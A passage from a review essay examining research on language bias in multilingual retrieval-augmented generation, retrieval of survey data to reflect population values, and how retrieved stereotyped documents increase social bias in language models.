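Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, isolated the effect of language on which of the documents in a prompt a model cites. They started with 270 English questions from a Reddit forum, each with a few relevant English documents, and had OpenAI's o3 write a short answer with citations to each question. They kept the 792 statements whose citations passed automatic checks for correctness. They then gave a model the documents and one statement, and tested whether it next wrote the number of the correct document. Between runs they changed only the language of that document, using machine translation into eight languages.

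All six open-weight models cited the right document most often when it was in English. Llama 3.3 70B was correct 85.9% of the time with English documents, 77.4% with French and 67.3% with Swahili. Aya 23, a small model trained for multilingual use (though not on Swahili), dropped from 60.0% with English to 22.4% with Swahili. Of the 48 comparisons between English and another language, 47 were statistically significant.

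Bad translations might explain some of this. Ki and colleagues found almost no relationship between estimated translation quality and accuracy, but when they repeated the test with another translation system whose Arabic was especially poor, accuracy on Arabic documents fell to between 16% and 26%. Very poor translation can therefore lower accuracy, but it is less likely to explain the main results, where Bengali had some of the better translations and one of the largest drops.

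A separate test examined whether a document's language could outweigh its relevance. Each prompt contained an English question, one document that answered it and one that was only on the same topic. When asked for the length of the Omo River in Ethiopia, the model cited an English document about the tributaries that form the river instead of a Korean document that gave the length as 760 kilometres.

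In 41 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the model cited the irrelevant document more often when only that document was in English than when both were. Gemma 3 27B, for example, cited the relevant document 94.4% of the time when both were in English and 86.2% when the relevant one was in Spanish. Ki and colleagues write that models "frequently" cite irrelevant English documents, which is too strong for most of these results. The models still usually cited the relevant document, and the lowest rate was 56.7%, for Aya 23 with Swahili.

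These figures are for questions in English. Ki and colleagues also used questions that native speakers had written in the eight other languages, and compared the original version of the right document with an English translation. All six models did better with the original in all eight languages. For Swahili questions, Gemma 3 27B was right 74.6% of the time with the Swahili document and 58.7% with the English version. The other documents in the prompt were also in the question's language, so the English version was the only one in a different language. Still, the result is consistent enough to suggest that the person in Seoul is at little risk from a bias towards English at this last step. The risk is greater for someone who asks about *jesa* in English when the best source is in Korean.

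It is unclear why generators do this. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) tested three open-weight models to see whether the cause is that a question and a document in the same language have more similar internal representations. It found that this similarity did not reliably predict which document a model credited.

### A preference for English, or more English to find?

Park and colleagues argue that retrievers' apparent preference for English mostly reflects how much of the evidence is in English. If a retriever works best when the question and document share a language, and most answers are in English, translating the question into English will help even if the retriever doesn't otherwise favour English. In their test, translating Korean questions into English raised the share with the right passage in the top 50 results from 15.6% to 24.8%.

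They also tried to measure the preference that remains after allowing for supply. The raw score, *s*, measures how strongly a retriever favours documents in language *d* for questions in language *q*. They used regression to predict it from a list of features, φ, and kept what the prediction missed:

$$
\text{adjusted preference}(q,d)=s(q,d)-\phi(q,d)^{\top}\beta+\mu
$$

The features include the size of each Wikipedia, the share of questions it has evidence for, the share of questions tied to that language's region, and how often documents in that language appear among the top 50 results. The regression estimates the weights, β. Adding back the average raw score, μ, keeps the adjusted scores on the original scale. For Korean questions, the score for English documents fell from 44.4 to 37.7 after the adjustment, while the score for Korean documents rose from 42.2 to 43.4.

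Park and colleagues conclude that retrievers fundamentally favour documents in the same language as the question. Their table supports this for four of the eight question languages: English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese. For French, Italian and Spanish questions, English documents still scored highest after the adjustment, and for Korean questions, Japanese documents scored very slightly higher than Korean ones.

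A bigger problem is that one of the features comes from the retriever's own results. If a retriever favoured documents because they were in English, English documents would fill more of the top 50, and the regression would subtract this as exposure. That feature had a correlation of over 0.99 with the raw preference score, so subtracting it was bound to remove most of the preference, whatever the cause.

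Another of their experiments suggests that English helps for reasons unrelated to supply. They kept the retrieved passages fixed and added an English version of the question to the prompt, and the average answer score rose from 63.1 to 71.6. Since the passages were the same, the gain must have come from how the generators processed them. The paper acknowledges that its adjustment covers retrievers and that generators may have their own preferences.

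The Emirati test is better evidence for the central claim about retrieval, because it equalised the supply of documents in each language instead of adjusting for it afterwards. As Park and colleagues would predict, the system did not favour English documents when the question was in Arabic. But Arabic documents were still at a disadvantage when the question was in English, and Ki and colleagues found the same weakness in citation with supply held constant. The exposure argument is therefore right that much of the advantage of English comes from there being more of it, but adding documents in other languages would not be enough to remove that advantage. A charity that fills a knowledge base with Hausa documents may still find that the system passes over them when its users write in English, as many educated Nigerians do.

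### Choosing the language for each question

If the best language varies from question to question, a system could choose it each time. Lee, Song and Kang (2026), in *CORAL*, built one that does this. A large language model called the planner reads the question and chooses up to three of 13 Wikipedias to search, always including the one in the question's language. The retriever returns five documents from each. A critic, which is the same large model with different instructions, then gives every document four scores from 0 to 5, for relevance, usefulness, specificity and compatibility with the question's language, culture and subject. It combines them into a total:

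$$
s_{\text{tot}}=s_{\text{rel}}+0.5\,(s_{\text{use}}+s_{\text{spec}}+s_{\text{comp}})
$$

A document passes only if each score is at least 2 and the total is at least 6. For the question about *jesa*, a detailed article on ancestral rites in China might score 5 for relevance, 3 for usefulness, 3 for specificity and 1 for compatibility, because it describes the wrong country. Its total is 5 + 0.5 × (3 + 3 + 1) = 8.5, but the critic rejects it because its compatibility score is below 2. A document that scores 2 on everything is also rejected, because its total is only 5.

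If the documents that pass are not enough to answer the question, the critic outputs a description of what is missing. The planner must then change the choice of Wikipedias, the search query or both, and the system searches again. In a sample of rewritten queries, more than half narrowed the search. Most questions needed only one round, and the average was 1.34 rounds on one test and 1.52 on the other. Finally, the five highest-scoring documents go to the generator.

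For the paper's bowing question, a search of all 13 Wikipedias at once returned pages on first-birthday parties, Confucianism and the autumn harvest festival, and some that mentioned *jesa* without describing the steps. CORAL found a Korean page that explained the bows.

The compatibility score is the most interesting part of the design and perhaps the weakest. It combines language match with cultural fit, so the critic could mark down a good document for being in the wrong language. The rating of cultural fit also comes from a single language model, and models are often wrong about customs. The paper does not report whether people from the cultures concerned agreed with the scores.

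The team tested CORAL on 5,081 everyday-life questions from BLEnD, all in English, and on 1,345 Korean-language questions about Korean culture from the CLIcK test. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, wrote the answers. The table gives its accuracy with CORAL and with several fixed methods. BLEnD's low-resource group consists of Amharic, Assamese, Azerbaijani, Hausa and Sundanese.

| Method | BLEnD, low-resource | BLEnD, mid-resource | BLEnD, high-resource | CLIcK |
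|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No retrieval | 55.65% | 63.06% | 69.29% | 48.10% |
| Wikipedia in the question's language | 56.80% | 65.47% | 71.31% | 53.53% |
| English Wikipedia, question translated | – | – | – | 56.06% |
| All 13 Wikipedias | 56.48% | 65.92% | 69.84% | 50.78% |
| All 13, documents translated into English | 57.83% | 66.83% | 69.76% | 53.75% |
| CORAL, GPT-OSS-120B planner | 60.47% | 69.10% | 73.51% | 58.66% |
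| CORAL, Qwen3-235B planner | 61.83% | 70.41% | 72.76% | 58.88% |

For the low-resource group, CORAL beat the best fixed method by 4.00 points and no retrieval by about 6. The abstract gives the low-resource gain as up to 3.58 points, but that figure matches the mid-resource column. The gains varied a lot between languages. With the Qwen planner, accuracy rose from 46.9% without retrieval to 55.8% on questions about Ethiopia, the Amharic-speaking country in the set, but only from 58.7% to 60.3% on questions about Assam. Every fixed method lowered accuracy on the Assam questions.

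When the team told the system which culture each BLEnD question was about and had it search only that culture's own Wikipedia, accuracy for the low-resource group fell to 51.89%, almost 4 points below no retrieval. This could be because these Wikipedias are small and may lack everyday facts, because the questions were in English, or because a 3-billion-parameter model probably reads Amharic or Assamese poorly. Whatever the cause, a page in Hausa is not automatically a good source on life in northern Nigeria. The planner seems to have avoided the problem by adding larger neighbouring languages, such as Indonesian for questions about West Java, where people speak Sundanese.

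The Korean results are stranger, because translating the questions and searching English Wikipedia scored higher (56.06%) than searching Korean Wikipedia (53.53%), even though the questions were about Korean culture. The small generator may work better with English text. The 2.5-point lead may also be an error, because an appendix table gives both methods 56.06%. The two methods also tie for every other generator in the appendix, which looks like a copying mistake in one set of results or the other.

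### How much of the gain comes from the bigger model?

CORAL's planner and critic have 120 billion or 235 billion parameters in total, while the model that answers has 3 billion. The large model could probably answer many of the questions without retrieval. As critic, it could favour documents that match its own answers, and as planner, it could put a correct guess into a rewritten query. The small model would then receive information from the large model as well as from Wikipedia.

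The paper does not rule this out. It doesn't report how the large models score when they answer the questions themselves, and none of the fixed methods has a large critic to filter its documents, though some use Qwen3-235B as a translator only. Adding CORAL's parts one at a time shows that they all contribute. With the Qwen planner, choosing which Wikipedias to search raised low-resource accuracy from 56.55% to 59.64%, and rewriting the queries raised it to 61.83%. But the same large model performs both steps, so the gains could come from the method, the planner's own knowledge, or both.

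Stronger generators gained less. Averaged over all the BLEnD questions, CORAL with the Qwen planner raised the no-retrieval score of Llama 3.2 3B by 5.7 points and that of Qwen3 8B, which started higher, by 2.5 points. This could be because some of the benefit is knowledge passing from a large model to a small one, but models with fewer wrong answers also generally have less to gain from documents. The fixed methods all lowered Qwen3 8B's score, by about half a point to two points, so careful selection seems to help.

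Two simple experiments would settle most of this. The first is to have Qwen3-235B, the planner, answer the questions without documents. If it scored well above 68%, CORAL's average with the small generator, anyone able to run the planner would do better to let it answer directly. The second is to give the fixed methods the same critic and measure how much of CORAL's lead remains.

The general approach has already moved on from a separate planner and a small generator. *MARS* (2026) trains a single agent to search Wikipedias in different languages with ordinary text-search commands. The agent is told that another language's Wikipedia may cover a subject better than the user's own, and that it should translate or transliterate names to match. Text search avoids ranking Arabic and English passages by similarity in one list, but the agent has to guess the right words in languages it may know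 badly.

Both systems can search only Wikipedia. Lee, Song and Kang note that much cultural knowledge is informal or circulates locally, and that encyclopedias often leave it out.

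## Can retrieved survey data make a model reflect a population's values?

Encyclopedias also seldom record how many people hold a view, but surveys do, and a model would need this information to reflect a population's values. In the main test of retrieving survey data, profiles from a large values survey improved two models' predictions of people's answers to other surveys by only 3 to 4 percentage points more than a short description of the person did. The test did not cover the advice models give, and the method could easily hide minority views.

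### What the World Values Survey records

Social scientists have run the World Values Survey since 1981, in rounds about five years apart. Trained interviewers question a nationally representative sample in each country face to face, usually at least 1,200 people (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, *PLURAL*, 2026). They ask, for instance, whether bribery is justifiable and whether men should have more right to a job than women. Many studies of models' values use these questions, although *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) raises doubts about how such studies compare models with people.

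The 2017–2022 round has 97,221 respondents. Even together with a sister survey, the European Values Study, it covers only 92 countries and territories.

The two axes of the values map account for over 70% of the variation between countries, according to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026). One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression.

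People within a country differ widely too. Yao and colleagues compared groups of different age, gender, region or ethnicity within the four Asian countries they studied. On a standard values questionnaire, groups within one culture differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between cultures.

### How ValuesRAG turns respondents into documents

In *ValuesRAG*, Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025) built a knowledge base in which each document describes one survey respondent. A model summarised the person's answers to 207 values questions under 13 topics, such as religion and social trust, then merged the summaries into one account of the person's values. It wrote a separate paragraph about the person's demographics. The team held back another 52 values questions for testing.

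The aim was to predict a person's answer to a question in a different survey. In one of the paper's examples, the person is a 27-year-old unemployed man in China with a postgraduate education and no religion, and the question is whether the number of children a couple has is a personal matter in which the government should not interfere.

The retriever compares the man's demographic paragraph with those of the respondents and returns the 100 most similar people. A reranker then keeps three. The first is a married clerical worker of 28 who values personal autonomy and is sceptical of institutions. The generator receives the three profiles, the man's demographics and the question, with instructions to find the people most like him, infer his answer from their values and choose an option. The paper gives neither the generator's answer nor the man's own.

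The search does not depend on the question, so the system would use the same three people to predict this man's views on children, God and immigration, even if their profiles had little to do with the topic.

### Demographics supply most of the gain

Seo and colleagues tested the method on six regional surveys with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted people's answers when given no information about the person, the demographic paragraph alone, or the paragraph plus the three retrieved profiles.

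| Survey | GPT-4o mini, no information | GPT-4o mini, demographics | GPT-4o mini, retrieval | Gemini, no information | Gemini, demographics | Gemini, retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Europe | 55.7% | 57.4% | 60.2% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 58.7% |
| United States | 60.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 64.1% | 74.9% | 76.9% |
| China | 40.2% | 48.1% | 53.9% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 53.4% |
| India | 61.1% | 61.6% | 70.0% | 60.2% | 60.5% | 67.9% |
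| Latin America | 42.0% | 47.4% | 50.3% | 41.5% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Africa | 39.2% | 55.6% | 59.5% | 41.8% | 52.6% | 54.7% |
| Average | 49.7% | 57.6% | 62.0% | 51.1% | 56.5% | 59.8% |

Adding demographics raised GPT-4o mini's average by 7.9 points, and adding the profiles raised it by another 4.3. For Gemini, the gains were 5.4 and 3.2 points. So for both models, nearly two thirds of the improvement came from demographics, which need no retrieval. In Latin America, Gemini did slightly worse with the profiles than with demographics alone.

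India is the encouraging exception. Demographics added less than a point there, while the profiles added 8.4 points for GPT-4o mini and 7.4 for Gemini. The Indian survey is largely about religion, national identity and tolerance, and the models may have known little about how Indians of different backgrounds answer such questions.

More profiles did not help. GPT-4o mini averaged 60.8% with one profile, 62.0% with three and 60.7% with ten.

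### What the accuracy scores prove

Before scoring, Seo and colleagues reduced every answer to agree or disagree, depending on which side of the scale's midpoint it fell. On a scale from 1 to 10, answers of 5 and 6 count as opposites, while 6 and 10 count as the same. They acknowledge that this may hide differences.

Random guessing between two possible answers would be right half the time. Several scores are below that, which ignorance alone would not explain. GPT-4o mini was right only 39.2% of the time in Africa without any information, so reversing all its answers would have scored 60.8%, better than retrieval's 59.5%. Reversing the answers would also have beaten retrieval in China and Latin America, and for both models. Perhaps the models leaned towards one side of the scale on questions where most people chose the other. If so, some of the gain from demographics and retrieval could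 come from correcting that lean, without much insight into individuals.

A useful comparison would be a program that always gives the commonest answer. If a share *p* of people agree with a statement, this program is right with probability

$$
\max(p,\,1-p)\geq 0.5
$$

This baseline can never average less than 50%, so it would have beaten Gemini with retrieval in Latin America. If the typical question split people 65 to 35, it would score 65%, above the retrieval average for either model. Seo and colleagues do not report it.

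*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested how well 16 models predicted World Values Survey answers on their full scales. Always giving the most common answer to each question overall scored 52.6%, about the same as GPT-4o's 52.8%. Giving each country's most common answer scored 63.2%, higher than any of the models. The 63.2% is slightly inflated because Ziaei worked out the most common answers from the same data used for scoring. A chatbot also rarely has a survey result for the exact question its user asks. Even so, a system presented as understanding people's values should predict their answers better than a table of the most common ones.

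A more revealing test used the 52 questions held back from the profiles and gave the model the respondent's own values summary, the best match retrieval could find. GPT-4o mini scored 68.9%, against 67.5% with demographics alone, and Gemini improved by less than a point. Better matching would therefore help little in this design. A short summary of 207 answers may leave out most of what would help, or the models may use it poorly.

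Even perfect predictions of people's survey answers would be of little help in deciding how to advise them. A woman who asks how to tell her parents that she is living with her boyfriend does not need to be told what women of her age and religion usually think of sex before marriage, because she probably already knows and may be asking for that very reason.

### Who counts as similar?

The system finds similar people using 31 demographic questions. The paper names only some of them, including country, sex, age, education, social class and employment status, and its examples add religion, ethnicity, income and marital status. None of the fields it names is sexuality, gender identity or caste. If the full list also lacks them, the system would match a gay man in Lagos with three Nigerian men of his age, education and religion, most of them probably straight, and tell the generator to infer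 his values from theirs. A chatbot should not start by attributing local norms to a user whom those norms would harm.

Seo and colleagues warn that demographic matching can reinforce stereotypes and treat group boundaries as fixed. They defend the method by arguing that three real people hold a variety of views, while a bare label such as "Protestant, 63" encourages a cliché. That is a fair point, but demographics may be a weak guide to people's views. Saakyan and colleagues analysed eight datasets in which people judged whether content was harmful or offensive. Age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity explained only about 5% of the differences between raters, and so did the part of the values map that their country belonged to. Safety ratings differ from survey answers, but the result suggests that demographically similar people often disagree.

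Three profiles are also too few to show much of that disagreement. Suppose 10% of the people who match a user reject the majority view, and the system in effect draws three of them at random. The chance that none of the three is a dissenter is

$$
(1-0.1)^3 = 0.9^3 = 0.729
$$

So 73% of the time, the generator sees no sign that anyone disagrees. If it follows the majority of its three profiles, the dissenting answer wins only when at least two of them dissent:

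$$
3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3 = 0.028
$$

A view held by 10% of people would then appear in under 3% of answers. With ten profiles, the chance of missing every dissenter falls to 35%, but using ten also lowered accuracy in the ValuesRAG test. The actual odds depend on whether dissenters share a trait that the system matches on. A young user will get more dissenters' profiles if most dissenters are young, but no user will if the only trait dissenters share is a sexuality that the survey never recorded.

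### Answers that are too much alike

The ValuesRAG scores measure how well the system predicts individuals. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that this does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. For that, one has to check whether its answers vary as much as people's do. Ziaei measured this by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of the real ones:

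$$
\sigma_r=\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}}{\sigma_{\text{people}}}
$$

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as people's, and 0 means the model always gives the same answer. In the example above, reducing a 10% minority to 2.8% gives a ratio of 0.55.

Ziaei gave models a description of a real respondent, about 60 words long, and had them predict that person's answers to some of six questions. The descriptions included demographics and values, such as "strongly traditional and authority-respecting". Across 12 countries, the ratio was 0.58 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini. Ziaei then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on other survey answers. It became the most accurate in the study, at 57.9%, but its ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was 0.70 to 0.87 for the Western countries but only 0.11 for Nigeria, so this model would make Nigerians look as if they nearly all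 agreed.

Much of the variety is lost before anyone adds survey data. An early version of the same model, trained only to continue text, gave more varied answers than people did, with a ratio of 1.22. The first stage of training it to follow instructions cut this ratio to 0.59 and raised accuracy by less than a point. Making the survey-trained model choose its words more randomly did not restore the variety. Retrieval systems use generators that have been through this kind of training, so they probably have the same problem.

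Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar effect between countries. They trained six small models on World Values Survey answers and gave them personas from 14 countries. All six became better at matching people's answers, but their own answers varied less between countries. On a measure of this variation, people score 37.9, while the models fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 before training to below 11 after it. Asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" for every persona. That answer is close to most people's, so it scores well on average even though it doesn't describe anyone in particular.

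For *PLURAL*, Agarwal and colleagues turned survey answers into about 500,000 training examples, each a dilemma with a preferred and a rejected response. Models trained on one country's examples gave answers more typical of that country. Raters from India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's answer over the original's about 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. But the models for different countries kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles. The training examples had kept most of the survey's variety, both within and between countries, so the loss must have happened during training.

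None of these studies tested retrieval, and Seo and colleagues did not measure spread. Retrieval could do less damage than training because it leaves the model unchanged and can draw on survey data from different people for different users. Calculating Ziaei's ratio for ValuesRAG's existing predictions would be an easy way to check this.

### Religious minorities in Asia

A model can match a country's overall survey results and still be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still gets the national figure of 50% right.

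*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, with a focus on religion. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match with public opinion, GPT-4o mini scored 95.2% on questions that did not mention religion and 90.2% on those that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 94.6% to 89.9%. Shankar and colleagues conclude that models consistently fail to represent religious views, but this overstates their results. On their two primary measures, GPT-4o mini barely changed and Gemini matched people slightly better on religious questions than on others.

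Their evidence about particular minorities is more worrying. The team asked GPT-4o mini which positive and negative scenarios about Indian religious groups were more plausible, then converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The negative rating exceeded the positive one by 28.9 points for Shia Muslims, 23.3 for Sunni Muslims, 16.8 for Jains and 16.5 for Parsis. The positive rating was higher for Hindus, by 13.0 points, and also for Sikhs and Christians, so the model did not treat all minorities alike. In chess, a 29-point lead means winning about 54% of games, so even the largest negative gap is modest, though it could add up over many answers.

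Shankar and colleagues did not test whether retrieval would help. Their Indian data come from the same Pew Research Center survey on which ValuesRAG made its largest gain, which is a hopeful sign. But Seo and colleagues report one figure for all of India, so it is unclear whether retrieval improved the results for Jains or Shia Muslims. The World Values Survey may also include too few of them to retrieve, since a group that makes up 0.5% of a country supplies about six people in a sample of 1,200.

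### Sampling many people instead of matching three

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) use the same survey in a way better suited to describing a population. To estimate opinion in Ghana, they sample many Ghanaian respondents, turn each person's answers to selected values questions into short descriptions, have a model answer a new question as each person, and average the results. A minority of 10% makes up about 10% of a large enough sample, so its representation no longer depends on chance in three draws.

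The team tested ten countries and 12 models, including GPT-5.4. For most combinations of model and country, this method estimated the average answer better than naming the country or describing people's demographics. Estimates improved most for countries that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the values made little difference, which suggests that the model was using what people had said and relying less on its associations with Ghana.

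The answers were still less varied than people's, so the team corrected them with a formula. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the model's probability for option *k* and *r<sub>k</sub>* is that option's number on the scale, the corrected probability is

$$
q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}
$$

Raising *T* above 1 spreads the probability over more options. This alone would usually pull the average answer towards the middle of the scale, so β is chosen to keep the average unchanged. The team set *T* using other questions, and the spread of the corrected answers came much closer to that of the human answers.

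This suits a researcher who wants to estimate public opinion. It is less useful for a chatbot, which would have to question dozens of simulated people before replying. The correction also adds variety but no information about what dissenters think or why.

### Retrieving a group's judgements

Surveys mostly ask about general principles, but a knowledge base could instead store people's judgements of actual chatbot answers. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, built one with four American groups: religious and non-religious Democrats, and religious and non-religious Republicans. Each entry contains a user's question and five types of response, such as different strategies for handling a controversial request. Members of each group rated every response from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. When a new question arrives, the system retrieves similar entries and shows the generator which responses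 the group liked and disliked.

Ordinary retrieval would choose entries only by similarity to the new question. Spica also considers whether members of the group agreed with each other (stability) and whether they had strong preferences (contrast). It combines the three into a prediction of how badly a stored entry, *x*′, would represent the group's views on the new question, *x*:

$$
\text{mismatch}(x,x')=w_d\,d(x,x')+w_s\,g_{\text{stability}}(x')+w_c\,g_{\text{contrast}}(x')+c
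$$

Here *d* is the distance between the two questions, and the team fitted the weights to people's ratings. Suppose two members both rate one response 5 and another 1. They agree, and the variance between the two responses is 4, so the entry shows a clear preference. If both had rated everything 3, they would still agree, but the contrast would be 0 and the entry would give the generator no information about which response they prefer.

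With GPT-4o, choosing examples by similarity alone raised ratings by 0.11 and 0.13 points among the two Democratic groups and lowered them by 0.07 and 0.11 among the two Republican groups, compared with answers written without examples. When Spica chose the examples, all four groups rated the answers 0.05 to 0.10 points higher than those written without examples. Both Republican groups rated Spica 0.16 points above similarity-based retrieval, but only the result for non-religious Republicans was significant (p = 0.044), which is weak evidence when four groups were tested. The gain across all groups combined was not significant, and Llama 3 8B hardly improved.

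These effects are tiny on a five-point scale. The bank guaranteed only two ratings per group for each entry, and agreement between two people is a poor measure of a group's norms. Even with more ratings, Spica may pass over entries that would reveal minorities within a group if it favours those on which the group agrees. It does give a community a way to show a model how its members want to be answered, which no values questionnaire does.

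### Situations and reasons

Re³Culture, a dataset Yao and colleagues published in October 2026, ties values to particular situations. Participants filled in questionnaires and also chose situations they considered realistic and important in their culture. For each situation, they ranked the values at stake, wrote the answer they thought right and listed responses to avoid. They did this once from their own point of view and once according to what they believed their community expected.

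The questionnaires predicted these choices poorly. When two values mattered in a situation, a person's own questionnaire put them in the right order about 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A language model had translated the values people named into the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes would push the figure towards 50%. But people's priorities changed with the subject. On average, they ranked conformity above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but well below it in questions about their own life choices. A profile that describes someone as "traditional" would be wrong about one of these subjects.

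Participants gave different reasons even when their answers agreed. One from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared about accuracy, while the second stressed public safety and social order. They would get the same score on an agree-or-disagree scale, although they might disagree about a true report that could cause panic.

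Ratings of chatbot answers can also fail to show why people gave them. Yao and colleagues examined why people in an earlier dataset preferred one answer to another, and found that 11.4% of the explanations mentioned values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Spica's questions came from the same dataset. Its raters judged appropriateness, which may reveal values better than a general preference does, but some of their ratings probably still reflect which answer was more useful.

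People's priorities were most alike when they shared a culture and were dealing with the same topic. This is the most practical result for retrieval, because a system could search for judgements by community and subject instead of using three demographic twins for every question. Yao and colleagues did not build such a system, and their data cover only four Asian cultures.

Recording personal and community views separately could matter even more to people who disagree with those around them. Models simulating community members nearly always gave answers closer to what participants thought others expected than to what participants themselves believed. A knowledge base that separated the two could let a chatbot tell a user what her neighbours expect without implying that they all believe in it.

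## Can retrieved documents make a model more prejudiced?

Documents that record a community's beliefs often include people's beliefs about one another. Some of these are prejudiced, and retrieval can pass them on to the model. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, put ten stereotyped sentences in the prompt, and gender bias rose in all 16 models they tested, including some that had shown almost none. Ordinary articles and web pages have had a more mixed effect, and in several tests they reduced the number of stereotyped answers.

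### Why a document can outweigh a model's training

Developers train models to avoid stereotypes but also to use the text in the prompt, and RAG prompts usually include an instruction to answer from the retrieved documents. If someone asks about a girl in a maths class, the retriever will probably find sentences about girls and maths, and any stereotype in those sentences goes into the prompt as if it were evidence.

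In one of the test questions, a boy and a girl who have just moved from another state join a maths class, and the model has to say who performs poorly in maths. Without documents, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered that there was not enough information. When the retriever supplied sentences including "Girls are better at reading and boys are better at math", the model chose the girl. Even if that sentence were true on average, it would not show which of these two students was struggling.

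### What stereotyped documents did to 16 models

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, has two versions of each scenario. The ambiguous version leaves out the information needed to answer, so the only correct choice is "unknown". The second version includes that information. For example, the ambiguous version might say that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, then ask which of them is the secretary. The second version would add that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking notes, so the correct answer is the man. The second version detects models that do well on the first only because they always choose "unknown".

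For the documents, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala combined nine datasets of short sentences about gender, race, religion and age, 64,142 in all. The sentences came in pairs, such as "women don't know how to drive" and "men don't know how to drive". The team could therefore have the retriever search only the stereotypes, only the reversed versions, or both. They scored the answers to ambiguous questions with

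$$
\text{bias score}=100\times\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}-n_{\text{reversed}}}{n_{\text{all}}}
$$

A model that answers 100 questions with 80 "unknowns", 17 stereotyped choices and 3 that reverse the stereotype scores 14. A model that never answers "unknown" and picks the stereotyped person 57 times out of 100 also scores 14, so the score measures which way a model leans, not how often it guesses.

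The table gives the average scores of six models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and four versions of Qwen2.5.

| Kind of bias | No retrieval | Stereotypes only | Both kinds | Reversed only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gender | 3.6 | 14.0 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Race | 4.2 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Religion | 10.0 | 15.1 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Age | 28.9 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 10.9 |

The paper reports amplification of all four kinds of bias, but average age bias hardly changed, and it fell in GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. These models were already so biased about age that the documents may have added little further bias.

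Stereotyped documents also made larger models more biased. Qwen2.5 72B chose "unknown" for 98% of the ambiguous gender questions without documents and 86% with stereotyped documents, and its bias score rose from about zero to 12.2. For o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025 and the newest generator in the study, the score rose from 2.1 to 9.7. These increases occurred even though the prompt described the retrieved sentences as "social impressions" and warned that they might contain stereotypes. When the question contained the answer, the documents had much less effect, and o4-mini stayed about 96% accurate whatever the retriever supplied.

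The reversed sentences brought the average gender score close to zero, but they didn't make the models guess less. GPT-3.5 chose "unknown" for 45% of the ambiguous gender questions without documents and for only 22% with the reversed sentences. It guessed more often, but its guesses were split more evenly between men and women. Adding insults about men to a collection of insults about women is therefore a poor remedy.

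As the team reduced the proportion of stereotypes in the collection from 100% to 0%, Qwen2.5 7B's gender score fell steadily from 24.0 to 10.2, about the same as without retrieval. Real collections rarely come near 100%, so the first column of results with documents is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

The effect also appeared in Chinese and Japanese. The average gender score across five models rose from 9.0 to 31.8 in Chinese and from 1.5 to 11.2 in Japanese. In Chinese, the scores also rose for race (1.8 to 8.1), religion (1.1 to 9.9) and age (15.7 to 20.8). In Japanese, the age score fell slightly, and the test had no questions on race or religion. Native speakers had adapted the questions to each culture, but the documents were machine translations of the English sentences. The results therefore show that models pick up stereotypes from Chinese and Japanese text, but they don't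 show how models would respond to the prejudices that Chinese and Japanese writers express.

### Clean documents and ordinary ones

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing stereotyped documents solves the problem. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two older Llama models, with document collections at three levels of censorship.

Between 20% and 100% of the documents in the uncensored collections were unfair. In one task, the models predicted American students' reading scores, and the team had falsified the unfair examples so that every girl scored high and every boy scored low. Across the tasks, 20% unfair documents was enough to produce biased answers, and the bias generally grew with the percentage.

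The partly censored collections excluded unfair documents about the group in the question but kept those about another group. GPT-4o's answers about race still became less fair when the collection had unfair documents about nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity. A different set of categories affected GPT-4o mini's answers, so the links between particular categories may not mean much.

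Even the fully censored collections made the GPT models less fair on age, gender and socioeconomic status. Hu and colleagues found that, with documents in the prompt, the models answered "I don't know" less often and named somebody more often. But their clean documents were BBQ scenarios that had a definite answer, together with that answer. Several of these in a prompt could easily lead a model to treat the next question as if it had a definite answer too. A collection of encyclopedia articles might not have this effect.

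Some evidence suggests that models answer more readily when given documents. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a man and a woman who were both correct answers, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for an influential philosopher. Mistral 7B refused every question without documents and fewer than 1% with one document. Gemma 2 9B's refusals fell from 97% to 15%. However, the researchers asked for an answer based on the context, so the models may have refused partly because there was no context.

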